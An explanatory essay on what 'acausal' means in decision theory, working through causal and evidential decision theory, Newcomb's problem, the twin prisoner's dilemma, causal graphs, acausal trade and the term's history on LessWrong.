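# What "acausal" means in decision theory, and why it does not deny causation

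## What do causal and evidential decision theory disagree about?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is uncertain what each option will lead to. "Acausal" describes theories in which things besides an act's effects can also count for or against it. The term is common on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, where a newcomer can easily mistake it for a claim that some things happen without causes. Understanding the term requires knowing about an older dispute between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Under CDT, an agent judges an act by the outcomes she can expect it to cause, whereas under EDT, she judges it by the outcomes she would expect on learning that she had done it. The two theories recommend the same act in most choices.

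### Expected utility, and the word "if"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she may as well go out. She overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. A sensible decision method has to let the probability of each outcome vary with the act.

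A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely that outcome is if the agent performs the act. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study. If she studies, passing has a utility of 1 and failing −8. If she doesn't, passing has a utility of 5 and failing −2. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Studying has the higher expected utility, so she should study.

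In general, for an act A and possible states of the world S₁, S₂ and so on:

EU(A) = P(S₁ if A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ if A) × U(A and S₂) + …

Causal and evidential decision theorists can both accept this formula, and both tell the agent to choose the act with the highest total. They disagree about how to read the "if".

Evidentialists read "the probability of state S if the agent does A" as the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A), which is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A. It is how confident the agent would be in S if she added "I do A" to what she already believes. Causal decision theorists read the "if" as a question about what would happen if she did A, so a state that A cannot influence keeps the probability it already had.

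The readings can differ because one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss does not affect the second. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives an example that involves a choice. A rational agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If an observer learned that she took the $1, he would guess that she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, that would not have made such a man appear, and she would have been $99 poorer.

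In the student's case, studying and passing go together because studying helps, so the evidential and causal numbers are the same. The two theories can disagree only when something the agent cares about correlates with her act but is not caused by it.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case of this kind, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing").

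The contents of the opaque box depend on a predictor, who has studied the agent and forecast her choice. The box contains the million if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and has gone away. The agent knows all this. Nozick asked readers to imagine a being in whose predictions they had "enormous confidence"; Yudkowsky and Soares set the predictor's accuracy at 99%. In Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an online explainer, and in many LessWrong discussions, the predictor is called Omega.

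| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let dollars stand for utility. An evidential agent asks how likely the box is to be full given each choice. If she one-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.99, because the predictor probably foresaw her choice. If she two-boxes, the box is full only if the predictor made a mistake, which has probability 0.01.

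- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box, and it isn't close.

A causal agent notices that nothing he does now can change what is in the opaque box. So whatever probability q he assigns to the box being full, he must use it for both options.

- One box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = $1,000,000q
- Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000,000q + $1,000

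Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, for every value of q. The agent can see that two-boxing is better without doing the arithmetic, because the lower entry in each column of the table, the one for two-boxing, is larger. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. The student used the same kind of argument for going out, but hers failed because her choice influenced which column she would end up in. Everyone agrees that the agent's choice here has no such influence.

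A causal agent who can follow his own reasoning can tell that he is going to take both boxes. He also knows that the predictor is good, so he should think the opaque box is almost certainly empty and put q at about 0.01. Two-boxing is then worth $11,000 to him on both theories, but they disagree about the value of one-boxing, the option he turns down. On the causal calculation, one-boxing is worth $10,000 in expectation, since the box is probably empty and leaving the $1,000 behind would not fill it. On the evidential calculation, it is worth $990,000, since one-boxing would be very strong evidence that the box was already full.

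The theories disagree even if the predictor's accuracy falls from 99% to slightly better than a coin toss, at least with these stakes and with utility proportional to money. Suppose the predictor is right with probability r, whichever way the agent chooses. The evidential value of taking one box is $1,000,000r and that of taking both is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000r, so evidential decision theory recommends one box when r is above 0.5005. Lewis (1979) derived this threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*.

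Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years over which answer is right, and they have not settled it.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Predictors of this quality are hard to come by. The same structure turns up, though, with two people and no predictor at all.

An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The agent cares only about her own payoff, and she knows that her twin weighs the same considerations in the same way.

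If she cooperates, her choice is excellent evidence that the twin is cooperating too. With a perfect twin, an evidential agent compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, so she cooperates. A causal agent notes that her choice has no effect in the other room. If q is now the probability that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth $1,000,000q and defecting is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so she defects. The twin makes the same calculation and also defects, so each of them leaves with $1,000.

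These are the expressions from Newcomb's problem with nothing altered except the meaning of q, and Lewis argued that the two puzzles are in fact one. In his staging, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars that is sitting in plain view, and each receives a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand alone. Defecting is taking the visible thousand. The other prisoner does the predictor's job, because what a similar person does in a similar predicament is a fairly good indication of what one will do oneself. Nor does it matter that Newcomb's predictor acts first. Lewis's point was that the prediction could come before the choice, at the same moment or afterwards, so long as the choice has no effect on it. (Lewis himself was a causal decision theorist. He would have taken both boxes, and he would have defected however closely his partner resembled him.)

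Because the threshold is so low, the two people need not be very similar. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two partners each get 5 years in prison if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves 8. If a prisoner is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does, her expected sentence, by evidential reasoning, is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years if she confesses and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if she stays silent. An evidential agent therefore stays silent. A causal agent confesses, since that shortens her sentence whatever her partner does. Lewis called prisoner's dilemmas "deplorably common in real life" and thought them the most down-to-earth Newcomb problems available. It is harder to say how many real ones involve enough similarity between the parties, but the disagreement does not depend on anyone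 having superhuman powers of prediction.

### Observing a barometer and setting one

The difference between the two calculations is easier to see with a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.

Low air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop, and it also tends to bring storms. In a diagram of these three variables, one arrow runs from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm, but no arrow joins needle and storm. The pressure is their *common cause*, an earlier event that produces both and so makes them correlate.

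Suppose that over 100 days the pressure falls on 20, and the needle drops on exactly those 20. Storms come on 15 of those days and on 4 of the other 80. The needle is therefore good evidence about the weather. Someone who sees it drop should put the chance of a storm at 15 in 20, or 75%, and someone who sees it stay up should put it at 4 in 80, or 5%.

Now suppose she opens the case and pushes the needle down with her finger. The chance of a storm is 19%, the same as on any day she knows nothing about. The air pressure no longer determines the needle's position, so the position is not evidence about the pressure or about storms. Setting a variable by hand like this is called an *intervention*. Judea Pearl, whose graphical account of causation Yudkowsky and Soares use, writes this one as do(needle = low). To calculate the effects of an intervention, one deletes every arrow that runs into the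 variable, gives the variable its new value, and recalculates only the variables downstream of it. Nothing is downstream of the needle in this graph, so nothing else changes. If she could somehow lower the air pressure itself, the arrows out of "pressure" would still be in place and the chance of a storm would rise to 75%.

So P(storm | needle = low) is 75% and P(storm | do(needle = low)) is 19%. An evidential agent evaluates its acts using ordinary conditional probabilities, like the first, while a causal agent uses "do" probabilities, like the second.

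In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice corresponds to the barometer needle, and her predisposition, meaning the settled facts about her that lead to her choice, corresponds to the air pressure. Through the predictor's study of her, the predisposition also leads to the contents of the box. When a causal agent considers one-boxing, he sets the act directly in his model of the situation, which removes the arrow from predisposition to act and leaves the chance of a full box at q. When an evidential agent considers one-boxing, she treats the act as evidence of her predisposition, and from that she infers that the box is full. The causal agent removes the arrow only in his model, and he does not have to believe that his actual choice is independent of his character.

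EDT does not recommend holding up a barometer's needle to prevent rain, though the barometer example can suggest that it does. A person who pushes the needle with her finger knows that air pressure did not move it, so its position gives her no evidence about storms, and the evidential probability is 19%, the same as the causal one. Newcomb's problem is different because the agent's act comes from the predisposition that the predictor studied, so her choice is evidence of that predisposition, just as an undisturbed needle is evidence of the air pressure.

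The usual statement that "EDT one-boxes" assumes that the agent's choice still tells her something about the prediction after she has taken account of everything else she knows. Anyone who has already measured the air pressure with a second instrument learns nothing more about storms by looking at the needle, because knowledge of the common cause *screens off* the evidence. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent in Newcomb's problem is often in this position. If her beliefs and desires are the common cause of her choice and of the prediction, and she knows what they are, then her choice tells her nothing more about the box, and EDT recommends taking both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records several replies. Some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires well enough, and an agent who does may still be unsure how they produce her choice, in which case the choice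 remains informative. The same defence of EDT is available in medical cases such as the smoking lesion problem, where a hidden condition leads to both smoking and cancer.

CDT can also be formulated without Pearl's graphs. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would obtain", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this into a published theory in 1978. In Lewis's later version, the agent averages over hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on her acts. These versions can differ in unusual cases, but they all recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

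Suppose a person looks at the barometer each morning and then decides whether to carry an umbrella. Her *act* is what she does that day, and her *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each reading she might get. With two readings and two acts, there are four policies: carry the umbrella always, never, only when the needle drops, or only when it stays up. Suppose also that carrying the umbrella counts as a loss of 1 and being caught in a storm without it counts as a loss of 10. Her average daily loss is then 1 if she always carries it and 1.9 if she never does. It is 0.6 if she carries it only when the needle drops, because she carries it on 20 days in 100 and gets wet on 4, and 2.3 if she carries it only when the needle stays up. The third policy is the best, and she would also arrive at it by picking the better act after each reading. Choosing a whole policy in advance gives the same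 result here as choosing one act at a time, because her policy does not affect the weather. The results can differ when somebody else is predicting what she would do on each reading.

### Which links may count

A causal agent and an evidential agent facing the same two boxes agree on the facts. Both accept that the opaque box is already full or empty, that taking the other box will not change it, and that the predictor was right because she had studied the person choosing. They can draw the same causal graph. The causal agent also accepts the correlation, and after choosing both boxes he would happily bet at long odds that the opaque one is empty.

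The two theories disagree about whether the correlation should count when an agent compares options. Evidential decision theory counts it in favour of one-boxing. Causal decision theory leaves it out, because it evaluates an act only by what the act brings about. The word "causal" refers to this restriction, and someone who rejects the restriction can also believe in causation.

Some evidentialists have doubts about causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some decision theorists resist CDT on positivist grounds, avoiding the notion of cause because nobody has managed to define it in terms of what one can observe. Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* is the classic exposition of EDT, had no such worry and left causal relations out of his principles for the sake of economy. Even the doubters' objection is about which concepts a theory of choice should rely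 on. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the general issue behind Newcomb's problem as whether the norms of practical rationality "involve causal notions". A meteorologist could answer no, accept EDT, and still believe that low pressure causes storms.

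## What does "acausal" mean, and where did the usage come from?

LessWrong has threads for basic questions that people feel embarrassed to ask. In one, *Stupid Questions Open Thread Round 2*, a newcomer asked what people there meant by "acausal". Several people answered, and their definitions did not match.

The longest answer explained the word as a contrast with CDT. A causal decision theorist ignores whatever a decision has no causal impact on, and "acausal", on this account, applies to the cases where something important then goes missing. The examples included Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma against a player who runs the same algorithm. The writer also listed four acausal decision theories. One was EDT. The others were timeless, updateless and ambient decision theory, three related proposals from LessWrong in which the agent chooses the output of a decision procedure, or a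 whole policy, instead of a single act. (The writer admitted to not really knowing what ambient decision theory was.)

Someone else defined one event as acausally affecting another if a causal graph has no path from the first to the second, but changing the first "necessitates" changing the second. This would usually be because of a common ancestor in the graph or "a logical property". A third person used the word more loosely, for anything "contrary to our intuitive notions of causality", such as the notion that causality must run forward in time. This person avoided graphs because theorists still disagree about how to formalise causation, and updateless decision theory seems able to do without a formal definition of it.

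One short answer mentioned causality that runs backwards in time. Another used Aristotle's kinds of cause to explain "acausal" as referring to formal or final causes (roughly, logical implications and purposes) rather than efficient causes, which physically bring things about. When somebody asked where to look this up, they were told not to bother.

Of these, the contrast with CDT is the best guide to how people on LessWrong use the word. The loose sense is too broad, since a working time machine would count as acausal even though it would be a cause, if a very strange one. The graph definition is the most precise, but it doesn't quite work as it stands.

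### The graph definition and the twins

Suppose 100 pairs of psychological twins play the prisoner's dilemma, and we call one member of each pair the agent and the other the twin. Both cooperate in 45 pairs, and both defect in 45. Only the agent cooperates in 5 pairs, and only the twin cooperates in the other 5. Half of the twins cooperate overall, but 90% cooperate when their agent does and 10% cooperate when their agent defects. In the causal graph, arrows run from the pair's shared character to each choice, and no arrow joins the choices.

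In the first condition, "path" has to mean a route that follows the arrows. The agent's choice is connected to her twin's through their shared character, but that route goes against the arrow from the character to her choice. No route that follows the arrows leads from her choice to her twin's, so the twins meet the condition.

Whether the twins meet the second condition depends on what counts as changing a choice. If a change is an intervention, as when somebody grabs the agent's hand and makes her press the button for "cooperate", her twin still cooperates with probability 50%. An intervention changes only what lies downstream of it, so the second condition fails in any graph that meets the first, and nothing is ever acausal on this reading.

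The change could instead be in what an observer learns about the agent's choice. The chance that her twin cooperates is then 90% or 10%, depending on what the observer learns. The twins therefore qualify if "necessitates" is weakened to "makes much more likely". But the barometer also qualifies, because learning its reading changes the chance of a storm, and hardly anyone wants to say that barometers acausally affect the weather.

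The definition may have been meant differently. If two perfect twins reason identically, the agent could not have reached a different answer unless her reasoning had gone differently, and then her twin would have reached that answer too. This reading still includes the barometer, since the needle would not have dropped unless the pressure had. The twins' case differs because one of the two events is a choice the agent is still making, but the graph doesn't show that difference.

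It seems better to include deliberation in the definition. *Acausal dependence* is then a link between a choice and an event the choice does not cause, where a decision theory counts that link in deliberation. So different theories recognise different acausal dependences. In the smoking lesion problem, the link between smoking and cancer is a reason not to smoke under a simple version of EDT, but not under timeless decision theory.

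Another person in the thread thought that two events could have both causal and acausal links, much as people can communicate verbally and non-verbally at the same time. If the agent phones her twin to report her choice before he has made his, an arrow runs from her choice to his, but the two still think alike. The graph definition excludes this case because a path now exists. So it is safer to apply "acausal" to a particular link than to a pair of events.

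### Theories, dependence and trade

People attach the adjective to several different nouns, and someone who accepts one of the resulting phrases need not accept the others.

An *acausal decision theory* is any decision theory that lets an agent judge an act or a policy by more than its causal effects. The phrase works like "non-Euclidean geometry", which covers geometries that disagree with one another but all drop one of Euclid's postulates. An acausal theory can still use causal notions. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky describes his theory as "an extension of causal decision networks", which are diagrams of the same kind as the barometer graph. In his account, an agent following the theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem and gives "the causal answer" in Solomon's problem, which has the same structure as the smoking lesion.

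The phrase "acausal dependence" is about events, and it implies both that the twins' choices match without either causing the other and that this match should count in deliberation. A causal decision theorist can accept the first claim but not the second.

LessWrong's wiki article *Acausal Trade* defines acausal trade as two agents each benefiting "by predicting what the other wants and doing it", though they may have no way to communicate or affect each other, and no direct evidence that the other exists. For such a trade to happen, suitable partners have to exist and each has to predict the other well enough, so someone could take one box in Newcomb's problem without hesitation and still doubt that any acausal trade has ever happened.

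In "acausal trade", the word "acausal" means that the agents have no causal contact with each other. Revisions to the *Acausal trade* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, show this. The first version (EA Forum, 2020) described cooperation between agents who can predict each other's decisions accurately enough, which also describes two shopkeepers who know each other well. In March 2021 an editor added that the agents cannot causally communicate or affect each other, and explained in a note that causal trade can also involve good predictions.

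Even "no contact" is ambiguous. The Alignment Forum post *Acausal Trade* compares a prisoner's dilemma against a copy in the next room with one against a copy in the next universe. In both cases, neither copy can affect the other while they choose, but the copies in adjacent rooms will interact afterwards. Because of this difference, the post's method for breaking up acausal trade works between universes but not between rooms.

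The word "trade" has critics too. A contributor to *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a 2026 LessWrong discussion, argued that acausal trade "is not about trade" but about coordination, in which things at different places or times carry out their parts of a shared policy.

### Where the usage came from

LessWrong readers connect the word with Gary Drescher, a computer scientist who wrote about choice in a deterministic world. One reader says that a chapter of his book *Good and Real* (Drescher 2006) defends cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma on grounds of "subjunctive reciprocity" or "acausal self-interest". According to the same reader, Drescher contrasts the causally self-interested question "What's in it for me?" with the acausal version, "How would I like it if others treated me that way?" The LessWrong wiki credits him with a slightly different phrase, "acausal subjunctive morality".

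These reports are secondhand, and readers evidently took other terms from the book too. In a July 2006 review, also titled *Good and Real*, Clark writes of a "subjunctive means-end relation", which he glosses as "a non-causal link", and never uses "acausal". In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Drescher argued for acting for the sake of things "our actions cannot change and cannot cause". According to a *Transcript* posted by a LessWrong member, he laid out the argument in twenty-odd minutes without using "acausal". The English word is older than 2006, but that year is a reasonable, if tentative, date for the decision-theoretic usage.

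The term's first appearance on LessWrong is harder to date. The site opened in 2009 and took over posts from an earlier blog, *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky had discussed Newcomb's problem in 2008. The uptake is usually dated to about 2008, which would mean it began on the earlier blog. An early use might well be in a comment, where it is easy to miss.

Among the posts LessWrong files under acausal trade, the earliest with that phrase in its title is "AI-Box Experiment – The Acausal Trade Argument", from 8 July 2011. The phrase is probably older, since the title would have made sense only to readers who already knew it, but how much older is unclear. One commenter tentatively credited the idea to Carl Shulman. A post called "Acausal romance" followed in February 2012, and the EA Forum's entry dates the wiki article, by Joshua Fox and others, to 12 March of that year. By 2023 LessWrong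 had posts on acausal coordination, acausal extortion and acausal normalcy.

At least one person tried to keep the meaning narrower. In a LessWrong exchange about standing up to bullies, this contributor wanted "acausal control" to mean controlling one possible world from another, and "ambient" or "logical" control to mean deciding how one's own world turns out. Newcomb's problem involves only one world, so it would presumably not have counted as acausal. The person being corrected replied that the new vocabulary was impossible to memorise, and that "acausal" was an informal umbrella term for winning behaviour that CDT doesn't seem to recommend. The first contributor then conceded that "correct" was too strong a word for the proposed usage. Judging by the question thread, the broader sense prevailed.

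### Rival words

The term "superrational" is older, coined in the 1980s by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter for players who reason alike and know that they do. The LessWrong wiki describes one of his games, in which twenty players who cannot communicate may each ask for a billion dollars, and a player who asks gets the money only if no one else does. If they all reach the same definite answer, either everyone asks or nobody does, so nobody gets the money. The best rule they can share is to ask with probability 1/20. The chance that exactly one player asks is then 20 × (1/20) × (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%, which gives each player a little under a 2% chance of the billion.

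The word fits that game and the twins case, but it doesn't fit Newcomb's problem very well, because the predictor is not in the agent's position and has no boxes to choose between. It is also too narrow for acausal trade, since according to the wiki the partners can be dissimilar and want different things.

"Subjunctive" refers to conditionals of the form "if I were to do this, that would be so". Drescher used the word, and Yudkowsky and Soares took it up in "subjunctive dependence", a relation they say holds when the behaviour of physical systems depends on the output of the same function. The word is apt because the dispute is over how to read such conditionals. But causal decision theorists also use them, and Stalnaker stated his 1972 suggestion for a causal theory in that form, so the word alone does not distinguish the two sides.

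"Timeless" has the advantage of not mentioning causes. The LessWrong wiki also uses the word beyond Yudkowsky's theory, calling the choice of an agent's source code "timeless" because one treats it as an optimisation problem over all possible programs. But "timeless" would be a confusing name for the whole family, since it already names one member. It also draws attention to the order of events, which doesn't matter in the twins' case.

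"Logical" is more informative because it describes the link instead of only denying that it is causal. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* opens with a voter who is considering staying home. She must decide whether to calculate the result as if only her own vote changed, or as if everyone sufficiently similar to her would stay home too. A logical decision theorist can say that these voters' choices are correlated because they are all working out the same problem. An evidential decision theorist may also count the other voters, but she needs only the correlation and does not care whether it comes from logic or upbringing. "Logical" therefore excludes EDT, which "acausal" includes.

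The philosopher John Leslie (1991) used another term, "quasi-causing", which has not caught on. He called the term ugly and said it did not mean true causation.

### The word in other fields

Engineers who work with signals call a filter acausal, or non-causal, if its output at a given moment depends on later input. Suppose someone smooths a day's temperature record by replacing each hour's reading with the average of that reading and its two neighbours. The smoothed value for noon then depends on the reading at one o'clock. She can do this only because she already has the whole day's record, and no device could do it live.

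The predictor in Newcomb's problem is a causal system by the engineers' test, because she fills the box using only information she has at the time. A reader who knows the engineers' sense of "acausal" may suppose instead that the contents of the box depend on the later choice, as the noon value depends on the one o'clock reading. The answer in the question thread about causality running backwards suggests a similar picture.

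Carl Jung used "acausal" in a different sense in *Synchronicity: An Acausal Connecting Principle*, a book about meaningful coincidences. In his best-known example, a patient was telling him about a dream of a golden scarab when a similar beetle tapped at the window. Jung believed that such events were connected by their meaning and that no cause explained the match.

The cases that decision theorists discuss are much more ordinary than the mysterious affinities that someone who comes to LessWrong from Jung may have in mind. If twins choose alike, the way they came to think alike explains it, and the evidential argument for cooperating rests on facts like that. An agent who learned that her twin had matched her a few times by luck would have no reason to expect it to happen again. Jung's coincidences would lose their interest if somebody found a common cause, but in the decision theory examples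 the common cause is usually part of the set-up.

### Is "acausal influence" a contradiction?

A commenter on LessWrong objected that "acausal influence" is "superficially a contradiction" and should be treated sceptically. The commenter could think of one defensible use, for objects that someone represents without perceiving them. A picture of the Death Star, the space station in *Star Wars*, has some of its features because without them it would be a picture of something else, even though no Death Star ever acted on the artist. But the commenter added that these might be "logical causes", and that people may call things acausal because they overlook such causes.

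The reply was that the terminology wasn't worth arguing over. "Acausal" makes sense as the opposite of "causal" in "causal decision theory", though "timeless" might have been better.

This is a convincing defence of "acausal decision theory". In "causal decision theory", the adjective describes what an agent should consider under the theory, and "acausal" can be used the same way. In "acausal influence", though, the adjective qualifies a noun that already means having an effect on something, and the theory's name doesn't explain how such an effect could be acausal. One could say that some adjectives cancel part of their noun's meaning, as a decoy duck is not a duck. Acausal influence would then be something that isn't influence but has a similar place in an agent's deliberation. That reading is consistent, and probably close to what most users mean, but a newcomer has no way of knowing that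 it is the intended one.

The word "influence" also implies a direction. If one event influences another, the second does not normally influence the first in the same respect. With perfect twins, "if I cooperated, she would" and "if she cooperated, I would" hold equally well, so the relation is the same in both directions. "Influence" also suggests that something changes, but nobody in these examples thinks that an empty box fills up.

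One LessWrong user read the claim that saving a murderer might have "an acausal consequence of leading to more murders in the past", said it made no sense as conventional English, and asked for a translation. Someone replied that a person who saves a murderer is disposed to do so, and that past murderers who judged that disposition correctly had less to deter them. This explanation involves no unusual causation, and it makes explicit the unstated assumption that the murderers knew something about the person.

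Another participant suggested that "acausal" mostly shows that the speaker knows better than to say "causal", and that scare quotes would do as well. The user who had asked for the translation still saw no need for the idiom, since one could just say that an earlier state of the world leads both to the murderers' behaviour and to the later decision. The other participant replied that the acausal wording is shorter because it lets a speaker leave out the earlier state and its date, though it has "a pretty rugged learning curve". That is a fair defence among people who can fill in the earlier state themselves. For anyone else, "dependence" or "link" is safer than "influence", and it helps to name what the choice and the other event have in common.

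## Does anything here happen without a cause or backwards in time?

No, in all the standard cases each event has ordinary, earlier causes, and no choice changes the past. The easiest way to check this is to follow Newcomb's problem from beginning to end as a physical process, leaving aside what the agent ought to do.

### Ten minutes of Newcomb's problem

Nozick's version doesn't specify how the predictor makes its prediction. *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (Drescher, 2009) describes a mechanism, given below with clock times added.

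1. At 12:00 the predictor takes a very detailed record of the agent and her surroundings.
2. At 12:01 a computer starts from that record and works out, faster than real time, what the agent will do when she reaches the boxes. The simulated agent takes only the opaque box.
3. At 12:03 the predictor reads this result, puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box and seals it.
4. At 12:10 the real agent reaches the boxes, thinks it over, and takes only the opaque box.

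The predictor put the money in the box because of the computer's result, and that result depended on what the agent was like at noon. The agent's state at noon also led to the choice at 12:10, through ten minutes of ordinary brain activity. So two chains of causes run forwards in time from the same starting point, and the choice belongs to only one of them. The million would still have been in the box if the agent had fainted at 12:09, but the predictor would almost certainly have left the box empty if a friend had persuaded the agent at 11:50 to two-box.

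The causal graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for this story has the same shape as the barometer's. The agent's predisposition is the common cause, with one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. A third arrow goes from the prediction to the opaque box. No arrow goes from the act to the box.

Their paper has another diagram of the same problem, in which an arrow does lead from the act back to the predisposition. The diagram shows what an evidential agent can infer from what, and they note beneath it that the arrow "does not represent causation". People often infer earlier events from later ones. For example, someone who counts the rings on a stump learns when the tree sprouted, but her counting did not cause it to sprout then.

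Could anyone build such a predictor? Drescher concedes that prediction this good is "a bit physically implausible", though he sees nothing logically impossible in it so long as the computer doesn't have to simulate itself. The opaque lid helps here. If the agent could learn the computer's result before choosing, the computer would have to include its own result among the things she reacts to. (A version with two transparent boxes needs an extra rule about what the simulated agent sees.)

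Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, lists more practical obstacles. Reading every detail of a living brain would probably mean frying it with X-rays. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know both the positions and the momenta of its particles. Small differences can also grow quickly. For example, a spectator's gravity is enough to disturb billiard balls bouncing on a frictionless table.

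A real predictor would therefore make mistakes. Leslie imagines a computer that is right only 92% of the time because its voltage fluctuates at random. The mistakes weaken the correlation between choice and prediction, but they don't add an arrow to the causal graph or reverse one. The same is true of a psychologist who predicts people's choices from a questionnaire and is right somewhat more often than not. The causal account doesn't require a deterministic universe, although several of the arguments below assume one for simplicity.

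### Why two things match

Two things can match because they share a history, because they carry out the same computation, or by coincidence. Newcomb's problem involves both a shared history and a shared computation, so it is better to start with simpler cases.

The barometer reading and the storm are linked only by a common cause in their past, since nothing in the weather computes what the needle will do. The same is true of smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion problem.

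Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the case of computation with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, though she may have misread the number, or a cosmic ray may have struck a circuit.

Two calculators can agree without a shared history. Any two on Earth have many of the same events in their history, including whatever led people to build calculators, so Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one built by humans and another built by aliens on the other side of the universe. The two civilisations discovered the axioms of arithmetic independently. The displays still agree, because 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in both places. Explaining this by some event in the remote past that influenced both civilisations would be strange and unnecessary.

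Each display has a complete causal explanation: somebody pressed the keys, current flowed through the circuits, and certain segments lit up. To explain why the two displays agree, we also need to know that both devices are doing the same sum and that the sum has one answer. That the sum has one answer is a mathematical fact, not an event that could precede and cause another event. (Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the devices subjunctive dependence, and remain agnostic about what a mathematical function is.) If the word "acausal" literally fits anything, it fits only this explanation of the match, and every physical event involved still has its causes.

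Coincidence is a different case. In the same paper, a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the Paris owner had bought a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still have been pink. Each colour has a cause, presumably a factory's choice of plastic, but nothing further explains why they match. If someone types 512 + 77 into both calculators, the displays will agree again, at 589, but if both calculators are replaced, there is no reason to expect the new ones to match in colour.

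People's behaviour can coincide in this way too, even when their characters differ. Leslie describes two men who each swallow twenty aspirins, one because he thinks it will cure him and the other because he hopes it will kill him.

In Newcomb's problem, the shared history is the record taken at noon, which explains why the computer is running a copy of this agent's reasoning and not somebody else's. The shared computation explains why the copy and the agent then reach the same answer. Drescher points out that the same kind of match is possible without any record. Someone who can add can predict a stranger's answer to a sum by working it out herself.

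### Raising a hand about the distant past

People who take "acausal" literally often think one-boxers hope to change the past. Drescher responds to this suspicion with an example that has no boxes or predictor.

Suppose the universe is deterministic, so that only one history can follow from its complete state at any moment. Drescher defines a property P, which a state has if the laws of physics, applied to it, imply that his right hand is up a billion years later. If he decides on a whim that he would like the universe of a billion years ago to have had P, he only has to raise his right hand, and the universe will turn out to have had P. If he would prefer that it had lacked P, he keeps his hand down.

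In a deterministic universe, whether a state has P depends entirely on how its particles are arranged at that moment. The arrangements with P differ physically from those without it, even though nobody could describe the difference without mentioning the hand. So this is a little more than a trick with words, though it can look like saying that a man who gets married today makes it true that his birth was the birth of a future husband.

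Drescher says that raising his hand does not *change* the past, because the state of a billion years ago either had P all along or never had it. It doesn't *cause* the past state either, since causes come before their effects and causal laws describe how later states develop from earlier ones. But he thinks he does *have a choice about* whether the past state had P, because it would have had P if he raised his hand and would have lacked it if he didn't, and he can choose whether to raise it with that in mind. He says he has exactly as much choice about P as about the position of his hand.

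Drescher's comparison with the hand depends on his answer to the fatalist, who thinks there is no point in doing anything in particular if everything is already determined. Drescher imagines a simple virtual world with an agent standing between some fruit and a cliff. The program fixes every event in that world from the start, including the agent's next move. The agent still works out what would happen if it went each way, prefers the fruit, and goes towards it. On Drescher's account, choosing consists of that comparison. Objecting that the agent makes no choice, since the result was determined, is like objecting that a computer doesn't really add up a column of numbers, since the total was determined too.

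An agent that makes the comparison will get more fruit than one that moves at random or gives up. Anyone designing agents to achieve their goals would therefore build in the comparison, and natural selection would favour it. The agent never falls from the cliff, partly because it considered the fall.

A reader of Drescher's talk objected to his calling the raising of the hand "inalterable". In a deterministic universe, a different action can't occur together with the same laws and earlier state, but it doesn't follow that the action is impossible by itself. The reader thought Drescher's main argument survived this correction, and it does, because it needs only the claim that a determined act can still be a chosen one.

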